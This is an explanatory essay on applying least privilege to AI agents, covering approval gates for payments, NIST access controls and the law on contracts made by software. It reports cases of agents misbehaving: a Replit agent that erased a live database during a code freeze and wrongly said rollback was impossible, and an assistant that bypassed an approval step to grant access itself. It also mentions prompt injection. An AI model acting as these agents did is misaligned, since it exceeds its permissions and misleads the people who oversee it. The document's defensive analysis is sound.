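# Least privilege for AI agents: withholding the power to make irreversible approvals

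## What it means to approve, and what least privilege asks of an AI agent

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Engineers have long applied it to employees' accounts, server processes and phone apps, and now have to apply it to AI agents. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions the agent can call to read or change something outside the model. Such an agent may be able to pay an invoice, merge code or sign a request. Some of these acts commit the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and nobody can undo them. One remedy is to let the agent do all the work leading up to a decision and have a human make it. Whether this works depends on how an agent acts and on what an approval is.

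### How an agent acts

A language model produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on Claude, says the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as the name of a payment tool followed by a supplier number and an amount. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model may then make another request, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle. Sometimes the vendor's servers run the code instead of the developer's, as Anthropic's do for web search, but the code is still run by a program other than the model.

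That program usually has to present a credential, such as a password, login session or key, to the system it calls. The receiving system checks the credential but has no information about the model's reasons. If the credential authorizes the release of payments, a well-formed request releases the payment, whether the model made it because of sound reasoning, a blunder or prompt injection, which is text placed in what an agent reads that the agent obeys as an instruction.

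A developer can therefore use training and instructions to change what the model is likely to request, and least privilege to limit what happens when it requests the wrong thing. The surrounding code can also take some choices away from the model. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values that the program already has, so a refund tool can get the order number from the code instead of the model. OpenAI gives this advice for reliability, but it also improves security because the model cannot choose the wrong order to refund.

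### The principles of 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the standard statement of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They held that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. The paper also lists several other principles, and an approval depends on three of them. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it, so a tool that nobody considered stays unavailable. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Separation of privilege means that a lock that needs two keys is stronger than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys and no single mistake or deception can then open it.

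Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access and that allows for human judgment. The term has fallen out of use, but the idea survives in what builders of agents call an approval gate, a check outside the model that holds an action until an authorised party approves it.

In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". That is a problem for anyone who relies on approvals, because a gate on the payment screen does little if the payment system also accepts commands through a programming interface that has no gate.

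Least privilege alone does not determine who should approve an action, because the permissions an agent needs depend on how its job is defined. An agent whose job is to pay suppliers needs the right to approve payments, but one that only prepares payments for a manager does not. Somebody has to define the job before the rule can be applied. The reason to leave approval out of the job comes from the two-key principle, which organisations call separation of duties and which bars whoever proposes a sensitive action from also approving it.

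Least privilege is hard to apply precisely to AI agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that a conventional program does a known set of things, whereas a language model can stand in for many programs at once. In practice, the paper adds, an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to agents' flexible execution, which makes them valuable but also tempts developers to grant broad tools and credentials at the start. The survey recommends applying least privilege at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments the call contains (such as amount and recipient), what data comes back, and what access a sub-agent inherits.

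Few people dispute the goal of least privilege. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists it among the clearest areas of emerging agreement on managing agents. Under its version of the principle, an agent's access should shrink and grow with the task, and the agent should need explicit authorisation for any further access. The principle is not yet enforceable regulation, as the document acknowledges, but security catalogues have long contained it, including the one examined in the next section.

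### Recommending, preparing, approving, executing

"The agent handled the payment" can mean four things. The agent may have recommended the payment, which leaves no trace in the payment system. It may have prepared the payment by drafting the exact order that someone will decide on, including the payee, account, amount and date. It may have approved the payment, which turns the draft into a commitment. Or it may have executed the payment by sending the order to the bank. These acts are easy to confuse in office software because one click often both approves and executes, and a good draft can make approval so quick that it feels like the last step of preparation.

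The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided decisions into similar steps, namely initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. They observed that organisations typically give initiation and implementation to the same people, and ratification and monitoring to others. They argued that this is because people who start and carry out decisions without bearing much of the financial result are more likely to stray from the interests of those who do bear it. Under this scheme, an agent could both prepare and send a payment, provided that someone else ratified it.

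Fama and Jensen's argument about firms applies fairly well to AI agents, since an agent bears none of the loss from a bad payment. Their account of when separating management from control is inefficient also applies. When one person or a few people have the relevant knowledge, it is efficient to let them both manage and control a decision, because detailed knowledge is hard to pass on. The same difficulty arises when an agent has read every invoice and the manager, who has the right to decide, has read none.

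The right to approve is a decision right, the recognised power to settle a question for an organisation and so direct its money and people. Jensen and Meckling (1992) identified two problems with such rights: determining who should exercise them, and ensuring that the holder uses them for the organisation's ends. Connecting an agent to a manager's account lets the agent exercise the manager's decision rights, often without anyone having considered whether it should.

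A binding approval is an act that a system or the law treats as the principal's commitment. The two may treat the same act differently. A payment system, for example, treats any click in the manager's session as the manager's own and sends the money, even if a court later finds that the manager never agreed to the payment.

### What makes an action irreversible

An irreversible action is one that nobody can undo in time, or that would be nearly as bad to undo as to leave in place. The obstacle may be technical, as when a program deletes data that has no backup. It may be legal, as when a company accepts a contract and cannot undo the acceptance by erasing it from its own records, because the other side now has rights. Or it may be practical, as when a message discloses a secret and the recipient still knows it after the company deletes the message.

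Agents, like people, misjudge whether actions can be undone. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides, recounts a case from July 2025 in which an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business community. The database held records on roughly 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent then reported that rollback was impossible, but a restore worked. This is a good reason to check irreversibility independently of the agent's report.

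Delays and undo windows make reversibility a matter of degree. Suppose a system holds an action for a time *W* before it takes final effect, and a person needs a time *D* to notice a problem and a further time *R* to stop the action. The action is reversible in practice only if *D* + *R* < *W*. If a company reviews its transfers at four every afternoon, a bad one can go unnoticed for almost 24 hours. A six-hour hold would miss many of these, while a 30-hour hold would cover them all if stopping a transfer takes less than six hours. A company that reconciles its accounts only on Fridays would need a hold of more than a week. Lengthening *W* sometimes takes less work than adding an approval, but it slows every legitimate payment and helps only when somebody is checking.

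Some actions are easier to reverse than others, so controls can vary in strictness. Under the scheme in the UT Austin slides, an agent can read files and edit its own working copy automatically, while changes to shared drafts trigger a notification. Emails, grades and software deployments require a human to approve the exact effect. Deleting data or replacing a root key requires two people or an emergency procedure with stronger logging.

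### A payment of $48,000

Suppose a company uses an AI purchasing agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent checks a $48,000 invoice against the purchase order and delivery record, then prepares the payment, which company rules require a finance manager to approve. Once the manager approves it, the payment system sends the transfer. The bank may be able to stop it for a short while. After that, getting the money back depends largely on the recipient, who may be the supplier or a fraudster who put a different account number on the invoice.

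What the agent can do depends mostly on whose account it uses.

| Action | Under the manager's login | Under its own limited account |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and delivery records | Yes | Yes |
| Draft the $48,000 payment and submit it | Yes | Yes |
| Approve that payment | Yes | No |
| Approve other payments awaiting the manager | Yes | No |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, if the manager can | No |
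| Read confirmation codes sent to the manager's mailbox | Yes, if the login opens the mailbox | No |
| Name that appears in the log | The manager's | The agent's |

The left-hand column contains far more than the task needs, and because of its last entry, an auditor could not tell afterwards whether the manager approved anything. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* warns finance departments about the same concentration of power, since an AI that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments can undo decades of segregated duties.

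Even so, borrowed logins are common. *Back to the Future*, by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that giving agents one's personal and work credentials has quickly become a common way to connect them. It calls for each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and entitlements, tied to the person or system that operates it. In a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, reported in Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 31% reported agents running under human identities, 43% reported shared service accounts, and 74% said that agents often receive more access than necessary. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the numbers are better evidence that the practice exists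 than of its exact extent.

The right-hand column doesn't make the agent harmless either. The agent can still copy a fraudulent account number into the draft, or attach a note that makes a dubious invoice look routine. It has no permission to approve, but it may have considerable influence over what the manager approves.

### Telling, asking and withholding

If the company only told the agent not to approve payments, the agent would still be able to approve them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) calls an instruction to seek approval before dangerous operations the natural first response. Such an instruction is easy to add and probably prevents many errors, but the agent's credentials work as well as before. In the Replit case, the user had repeatedly ordered a code freeze, but the agent's credentials still gave it access to the live database.

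Alternatively, the company could put an approval gate between the model's request and its execution. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a deployed system for scientific computing, has three settings. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user applies them. At "approve", the agent can act, but it needs the user's confirmation to submit a workflow or to change anything outside the user's project directories. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. A gate is vulnerable when it shares an account with the agent, because the agent could change its own permission settings. The developers therefore require confirmation for writes in the user's home directory but outside the project directories, since such a write could alter those settings.

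Agents can also try to bypass an approval step without being told to. *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, published in Biometric Update, describes a test of an assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request within seconds and tried to grant the access directly. This is one anecdote, but nobody had attacked the system or asked the agent to skip the request. The author concludes that a record of approval means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button, and recommends that confirming a risky action require something an agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login key held on a person's device).

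The remaining option is to give the agent no means of approving. In the payment example, the agent's account has no approval right, the manager approves in a separate session that the agent cannot reach, and the payment system accepts no other approval. A misled or overeager model can then request approval repeatedly but cannot grant it. For this to work, the company's payment software must treat preparing and approving a payment as separate rights, and there must be no other route to the same result. An agent that can freely use the manager's laptop, where the manager is already logged in, can still approve payments. A NIST publication warns that even a tightly limited agent may find an orphaned credential and use it.

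Requiring a manager's approval also delays legitimate payments whenever the manager is ill. Narrow accounts produce false denials, meaning legitimate actions that a security system refuses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that designers count these, along with delay and the burden on users, alongside the attacks prevented. That burden can also weaken the protection. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains that a broad grant leaves spare access for an injected instruction to exploit, while a narrow grant with an approval for every extension shifts work to users, who are likely to approve broad increases just to get on with their tasks. A finance manager who approves 60 payments a day without reading them provides no real second check. An organisation therefore has to decide when it can actually leave an agent without the means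 to approve, and when doing so is worth the drawbacks.

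## What the NIST access controls require of an agent acting for a person

US federal agencies choose their security safeguards from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, better known as SP 800-53, and many companies use the catalogue voluntarily. Each safeguard, or control, has a code, a short requirement and a discussion of how to apply it. Many also have numbered additions called enhancements. For example, AC-6 is the control on least privilege, and AC-6(9) is its ninth enhancement. Many requirements contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as which actions need two approvals, so two companies can follow the same control and set very different rules for the same agent.

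### Why AC-6 covers agents

AC-6 requires an organisation to give "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" only the access that is "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". A process is a running program, so the rule covers software that carries out a model's requests on behalf of the organisation or one of its staff. It applies even though a model decides what to request, because the wording depends only on whom the program acts for.

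In its discussion of AC-6, NIST adds that processes should run with no more privilege than the organisation's work requires, and that organisations should consider creating extra roles and accounts to achieve this. The purchasing agent's own limited account is one such account, but running the agent under the finance manager's login is hard to reconcile with the control.

STIG Viewer's *Least Privilege*, a reference page on the control, places AC-6 in the moderate and high baselines, the starting sets of controls for systems where a breach would do serious harm or worse. Low-impact systems don't require it. But each impact rating covers one system, and an agent may hold credentials for several, so an organisation that connects an agent to a low-impact calendar should still check what else the agent can reach.

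### The enhancements that bear on approval

AC-6(2) requires people whose accounts can reach security functions, such as creating accounts or setting permissions, to use an ordinary account for other work. If the finance manager also administers the payment software, an agent that helps with invoices should not run in the administrator session, where it could grant itself approval rights. AC-6(5) restricts privileged accounts to the staff or roles the organisation names.

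The enhancement AC-6(9) requires a company to log every use of a privileged function, and AC-6(10) requires it to prevent non-privileged users from executing such functions. To apply these requirements to approvals, the company has to classify approval as a privileged function itself. NIST's examples of privileged functions are disabling or circumventing security controls, establishing accounts, checking system integrity and managing cryptographic keys. Approving a payment is a business decision and is not among them. A company that simply adopted the examples would log the creation of a new account but not the approval of a $48,000 transfer, and AC-6(10) would not stop the agent from approving it.

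Once it has done so, AC-6(3) becomes useful. It allows privileged commands over a network only for compelling operational needs, and the organisation must document the reasons. Agents mostly work over networks, through programming interfaces, so the company would have to remove the approve command from its payment system's interface or write down why a program needs it. Doing either would show the company that programs can approve payments without going through the payment screen, which makes a check on that screen worthless.

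AC-6(8) forbids software that the organisation names from running at a higher privilege level than the person who runs it, so that users do not gain power indirectly. Without this limit, a purchasing clerk who cannot approve payments could get one approved by asking an agent that can, even though the clerk's own permissions have not changed.

AC-6(7) requires periodic reviews of privileges. In security guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes why agents need them. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. When the work expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, the agent needs write access too, and the team grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft calls this scope creep quiet and incremental, and says teams rarely revisit it.

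### When approving is part of the job

A company can apply all of these enhancements and still let the agent approve payments, because AC-6, like least privilege in general, lets the company define the agent's job. If the company defines that job as "pay supplier invoices up to $50,000", an auditor checking AC-6 alone would have no reason to object to the agent's right to approve those payments.

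Leaving that choice to the organisation is probably right for a general catalogue. Many automatic approvals are harmless, and a rule against all of them would prohibit even a standing order for an electricity bill. But anyone who wants to reserve binding approvals for people then has to rely on other controls.

The obvious control is AC-5, on separation of duties, which requires the organisation to identify and document which duties of individuals need separating, then set access rights to match. The aim is to prevent a person with legitimate privileges from misusing them without an accomplice. NIST warns that violations can span several systems. This is a practical concern with agents, because one agent may have drafting rights in the payment software, editing rights in the supplier database and access to the mailbox that receives confirmation codes. Microsoft similarly observes that an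 agent connected to email, files, tickets and a code repository can look low-risk when each connection is considered separately, and recommends analysing the permissions together.

AC-5 is written for individuals and roles, so applying it to an agent depends on whom the agent acts for. If the purchasing agent acts for the finance manager, the manager is in effect both preparing and approving the payment. The manager's review may still catch the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't stop a dishonest manager from having the agent draft a payment to a friend's company and then approving it. To separate the duties, the company should put the agent under the purchasing department and bar the manager from directing its drafts.

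### Two approvers, and whether one can be an agent

AC-3(2), on dual authorization, is stricter. The organisation lists commands or other actions that the system carries out only with the approval of "two authorized individuals". Having an agent prepare a payment for one manager to approve does not meet this standard, because only one individual has approved the payment. A second person, perhaps the financial controller, would also have to approve it. NIST suggests rotating the approval duty to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to consider the risk of waiting for two approvals when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response.

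The wording of AC-3(2) suggests that the agent cannot be the second approver. It refers only to "individuals", whereas NIST adds "processes acting on behalf of users" in AC-6 and a similar phrase in its control on non-repudiation. A company that wanted to count the agent could reply that "individuals" appears in the discussion of AC-3(2) and not in the requirement, which is only to enforce dual authorization. It could also point out that the catalogue accepts automated checks elsewhere. Under AU-10(3), for example, the reviewer that clears information for release may be an automated function if it is separate from the function that releases it.

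Neither reply is very persuasive. NIST uses the discussion to explain what dual authorization is, and accepting an automated reviewer for one purpose does not make it one of two individuals for another. In practice, if the agent acts for the manager who gives the other approval, the company has obtained the same person's consent twice. If two agents run on the same model, a well-forged invoice may mislead both, and rotating them as NIST suggests would only replace one copy of the model with another. An agent can be a useful extra check, but a company that claims to follow AC-3(2) should still have two people approve the payment.

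### Trusted path and non-repudiation

Even when the right people hold the power to approve, the agent may be able to interfere with how they use it. An agent that operates the manager's computer can move the pointer, and may be able to display a window that looks like the payment system's. SC-11, on trusted paths, requires an isolated channel between the user and the trusted parts of the system. Only the user or the system's security functions can activate it, and untrusted applications cannot read or change the user's responses. A familiar example is Ctrl+Alt+Delete, which was meant to start a login in a way that other programs could not hijack, although NIST cautions that such key combinations do not provide a trusted path on every platform. SC-11(1) adds that the user must be able to recognise the channel unmistakably, for instance because it appears in an area of the display that other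 applications cannot access.

SC-11 requires a trusted path for at least logging in and re-authenticating, so the company has to add payment approval to the list. The trusted path protects the exchange between the manager and the payment system, but it doesn't check whether the payment is legitimate. If the agent has copied a fraudster's account number into the draft, the trusted screen will show that number accurately, and the manager still has to notice that it is wrong.

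AU-10, on non-repudiation, requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed an action the organisation has chosen to cover. NIST's examples include signing a contract and approving a procurement request. Digital signatures can provide this evidence, but a signature proves only that someone or something used a key. If the agent can use the manager's key, the signature on the $48,000 order doesn't show which of them approved it. Separate keys would show which one did, but they don't determine who should approve the order. A company could comply with AU-10 by proving beyond doubt that its agent approved the payment, because the control accepts evidence about processes.

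AU-10(4) comes close to effect binding, which ties an approval to one exact action. At the point of release, the organisation must check that the reviewer's identity is still bound to the information reviewed, so that nobody can alter the information between review and release. NIST suggests using cryptographic checksums, which are short values computed from a document that change when the document does. The enhancement applies to information passing between security domains, such as networks with different classifications, but the same check would reveal that an agent had swapped the account number after the manager approved the draft.

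### The $48,000 payment under the controls

The table shows one way to apply these controls to the invoice. The settings are examples, since NIST leaves the choice of actions and limits to the organisation.

| Control | Setting for the payment | Evidence an auditor would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | The agent's account can read invoices and submit drafts but cannot approve | A list of the account's permissions, and a test approval that the system refused |
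| AC-6(9) and (10), privileged functions | The company classes approval as privileged, logs it and blocks it for the agent | Log entries for approvals and for refused attempts |
| AC-5, separation of duties | Purchasing runs the agent, and the finance manager approves | The written division of duties, with access lists for every system the agent can reach |
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Payments above $25,000 need the manager and the controller | Approvals from two people's accounts, both dated before release |
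| SC-11, trusted path | Both approve on a channel that the agent's software cannot reach | The configuration, and a failed attempt to approve from the agent's environment |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Each approver's key signs the payee, account, amount and date | Signatures that match the order the bank received |

An auditor could find nothing wrong in any row even if the approvers never read what they approve. The evidence shows that the system sent requests to the right people and recorded their answers, but it is much harder to audit whether those people considered the requests.

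### NIST's work on agents

NIST is adapting its general controls to AI, but its guidance for agents is unfinished. In August 2025 it proposed a series of overlays, which are versions of the SP 800-53 controls fitted to particular kinds of system. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), lists five proposed uses, including single agents and systems of several agents. The page has no overlay text for agents, only an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. The project took its present name on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

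A second project deals directly with agents' identity and access. It belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions it will need. They also asked how to bind an agent's identity to a human's when a person has to authorise an action, and how to trace what the agent did back to that authorisation.

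AC-6 works best when an organisation can list a task's needs beforehand, but an agent's needs can be hard to predict. An agent investigating a disputed invoice might need the delivery record, the contract or an email from March. Some newer standards let a program request narrow access as the need arises. In an August 2026 blog post, NIST points to one of these, Rich Authorization Requests, which replaces the coarse permissions in traditional access tokens with detailed ones. Approval is easier to restrict than reading, because a company can decide before the agent starts that it may never approve payments, even if the company doesn't know which documents it will need.

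The concept paper drew over 600 formal submissions, according to the conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project has since released a summary of them on a new online resource hub, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Ryan Galluzzo, who helped write the paper, said at a conference that respondents disagreed about whether agents need new kinds of standards or extensions of existing ones, and that more of them favoured extensions (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*). He also said that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts such work.

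The August post, which drew on the same comments, warns that people who are asked for approval too often start approving by reflex. NIST compares this to attacks in which a criminal sends login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one. Habitual approval weakens the accountability and non-repudiation that approval is meant to provide. One remedy the post mentions is an approved "flight plan", where the person agrees to a planned set of actions instead of being asked about each.

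Agents can also use such requests to obtain credentials. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent ask its user for more information. If the agent asks for a password and gets one, it can impersonate the user, which defeats the purpose of the separate accounts that AC-6 encourages. The protocol warns against using the feature for sensitive information.

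*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for human involvement when the stakes rise. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, so the decision about access is made outside the model. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not meet every principle. The project is due to end with a practice guide containing working examples, and until then organisations have to adapt the general controls themselves.

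### Human approval and policy engines in industry guidance

Industry guidance goes further in dividing decisions between people and policy engines, programs that accept or refuse requests by fixed rules. FINOS's *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework*, written for financial services, requires human approval for operations above a risk threshold and for an agent that needs temporary access beyond its normal role. Otherwise it relies largely on software, with a "tool manager" that checks the agent's identity, role and request before any tool runs. The rules can become stricter depending on the value of a transaction, the sensitivity of the customer or the time of day.

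FINOS treats a policy held only in the agent's prompt as "guidance, not enforcement", and counts a gate as enforcement only if the agent cannot alter, restart or bypass it. The rules must also check the values in a request, not just its form. FINOS's example is two deletion commands with the same structure, one for a single folder and the other for the entire file system. Checking only the form of a payment request can also miss fraud, because a fraudster's account number can be in the same valid format as the supplier's. A policy engine that compares the number with a verified supplier record will probably catch the substitution more reliably than a busy manager. It helps less when the supplier is genuine but the company should not have ordered the goods.

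FINOS applies the same division to model-written code. The code runs without credentials in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and produces "a proposal, not an effect". Applying the result is a separate action that a person can review or a gate can hold.

FINOS also summarises two entries from lists by OWASP, a software security organisation. The 2025 entry on "excessive agency" gives the example of an extension that is meant to run one shell command but fails to block others, and recommends keeping extensions and their permissions to a minimum. The entry on unexpected code execution, from the 2026 list for agents, recommends keeping a version-controlled list of what may run automatically and validating code before it runs. With such a list, people approve a class of action once and software then allows each instance. This is reasonable for running tests but much less so for payments, where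 the damage depends on the details of each payment.

Microsoft also combines rules with approvals. It recommends an explicit list of permitted tools, short-lived extra privileges, and a fresh authorisation check by every system the agent calls. Deletions, exports and changes of privilege need a "step-up" approval, an additional one at the moment of the action. Each agent should have a human owner responsible for approvals, though Microsoft does not specify that a person must grant every one. It is more definite about logs, which should record the agent, its role and effective scope, the action, the resource and any user the agent acted for, with identifiers that link the steps across systems. Without these details, an investigator might know which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call.

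The guidance differs most on whether an agent may approve another agent's actions. In comments to NIST, the identity company SpruceID proposed that an agent needing more permissions should ask a human or another authorised agent, in a request that the approver can understand out of context. FINOS wants several agents of different types to take part in approving high-risk operations, so that no agent can complete one alone. Agents of different types may be harder to mislead together than copies of one agent, but they can share a model and its errors. FINOS's examples also bar compliance agents from approving anything, so each institution has to work out what such an agent contributes to an approval.

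These recommendations describe what FINOS and Microsoft expect of a careful organisation. Neither offers measurements showing that its mix of rules and human approvals prevents more losses than another would. The details of the rules matter a good deal. A company that requires human approval above $50,000 would let software release the $48,000 payment by itself. Unless its rules also add related payments together, the software could pay two $30,000 invoices without approval, even though a single $60,000 invoice would need a manager's approval.

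## When a machine's approval binds a person in law

An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot owe a debt or be sued. When one accepts a supplier's offer, the law must attribute the acceptance to someone else or to no one. Long before language models existed, legislators chose to attribute the actions of automated systems to someone, usually the person or company using the software. A company that forbids its agent to approve purchases therefore needs to know whether the ban has any legal effect once the agent has sent an acceptance. For a few acts, such as prescribing opioids, the law instead requires a human to perform the decisive step.

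### Contracts made by software

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for state legislatures to enact. According to the law firm Proskauer's guide *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. This definition covers both an online shop's order system and a purchasing agent built on a language model.

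Section 14 contains three rules. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one, for instance when a shopper clicks a button knowing that the shop's system will then complete the sale. Ordinary contract law determines the contract's terms. Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions* repeats all three rules almost word for word.

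Contracts normally require intention, which is a problem when one side is a program. The commissioners say in their official comments that the intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. They regard an electronic agent as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. Section 9 therefore attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, and the commissioners count the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. In one of their examples, an owner programs a computer to order goods when it receives certain inventory information. If the order includes the owner's name, both the order and the signature are the owner's.

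An inventory program is an easier case than a language model, because its owner chose in advance what would trigger an order. The commissioners assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming, but thought AI might one day produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. If an agent does something nobody programmed, a court seems more likely to hold the user responsible than to conclude that nobody intended the act, because under the commissioners' comments, intention can come from using a machine as well as from programming it. If users were not responsible, a company could escape its contracts by choosing less predictable software.

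Federal law has a similar but narrower provision in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, usually called the E-SIGN Act. Nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, "so long as" the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines when an action is attributable. E-SIGN lets states replace its general rule by adopting the uniform act, so the federal provision matters most in New York, which has not adopted that act.

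These statutes remove one objection to a contract but leave the others. The uniform act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though their conduct can be enough to show this agreement. A person can still avoid being bound by a signature by proving fraud or forgery. Even when a record is attributable to someone, its legal effect depends on the circumstances and any agreement between the parties.

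### What an internal ban is worth against a supplier

Suppose the purchasing agent can answer suppliers through the company's order system, but company policy lets only the finance manager accept offers above $10,000. A supplier who has never seen the policy offers equipment for $48,000, and the agent accepts.

The company has arguments under the uniform act. The comments on section 9 give the example of an employee who signs an order "pursuant to authority", and the inventory computer in the other example stays within its parameters, so neither example involves anyone or anything exceeding a limit. The company could also point out that the act defines an automated transaction as one in which nobody reviews one or both sides' acts "in the ordinary course", whereas its own ordinary course includes the manager's review. If a salesperson handled the supplier's side by hand, section 14 might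 not apply.

But the supplier doesn't need section 14 if it can show that the acceptance was the company's act. Section 9 lets it show this in any manner, including with evidence of a security procedure. An acceptance sent from the company's authenticated account, through a system the company set up for dealing with suppliers, would be strong evidence. The company would then be relying on a limit that it had not disclosed to the supplier or built into the system.

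The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) deals with unexpected actions more directly. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts commercial laws for countries to enact, adopted the text in July 2024 and published it the next year with an article-by-article guide. The model law has no force until a country enacts it, but it shows how lawmakers are thinking about newer systems. It expressly covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", including those that may respond differently to the same input.

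Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no human reviewed the actions that formed it. Article 7 determines whose actions they were. If the parties agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated action, that procedure governs. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for such actions. To identify this person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. That person need not have known about the particular step, and an unexpected outcome alone is not a reason to deny attribution.

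UNCITRAL distinguishes attribution, which identifies the person behind an output, from liability. Other law, such as the rules on mistake, determines the legal consequences. This distinction allows for an optional article 8, which countries can enact if their existing law seems inadequate. Under article 8, the supplier cannot rely on the agent's acceptance if the company could not reasonably have expected that acceptance and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

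The company in the example would have trouble meeting either condition. It gave the agent a tool for sending acceptances, and its policy suggests it had considered that the agent might send an unwanted one. The supplier saw an ordinary acceptance of an ordinary offer. The company would have a better case if the agent had agreed to pay $4.8 million for the same equipment, because the supplier would have had good reason to suspect an error.

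A company can protect itself better by leaving the agent no means of accepting an offer. Removing a button from the order system is not enough, because an agent with unrestricted access to email may be able to accept by writing to the supplier. The comments on the uniform act treat a name typed in an email purchase order as a signature, so an agent permitted only to send messages could still give a binding approval. The company could have software hold outgoing messages to suppliers until someone has checked them, or restrict the agent to templates that cannot be read as an acceptance.

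The company can also tell its suppliers about the limit, preferably in their contract. According to the UNCITRAL guide, an automated action may lack effect because a contract requires human involvement. The terms could provide that no order above $10,000 binds the company without the finance manager's signature, and set out how to check the signature. Signed payment mandates are one technical way to record this approval. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard clauses for businesses that use automated systems. The European Law Institute had not yet approved the May 2026 version.

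Under section 10 of the uniform act, a party can also avoid the effect of an error if both parties agreed to use a security procedure to detect errors, only that party followed it, and the procedure would have caught the error. Suppose the company and supplier agree to confirm large orders by telephone. The agent orders 1,000 machines instead of 100, and the supplier ships them without answering the company's confirmation call. The company would have a good claim to avoid the order if it had followed the procedure itself.

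Section 10 also protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, follow the other party's instructions to return or destroy whatever was received, and not have benefited from it. A company cannot use this protection when its own agent makes the mistake. The commissioners classify that as a system error, so the company must rely on any agreed security procedure, its contract and the general law of mistake. A customer who types the wrong quantity into an ordering agent that offers no chance to correct it may therefore find it easier to cancel than a company whose own agent orders the wrong quantity.

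### Liability for what a chatbot tells a customer

A program can cost its principal money without accepting anything. One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not consider requests made after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within the 90 days and did not get the refund.

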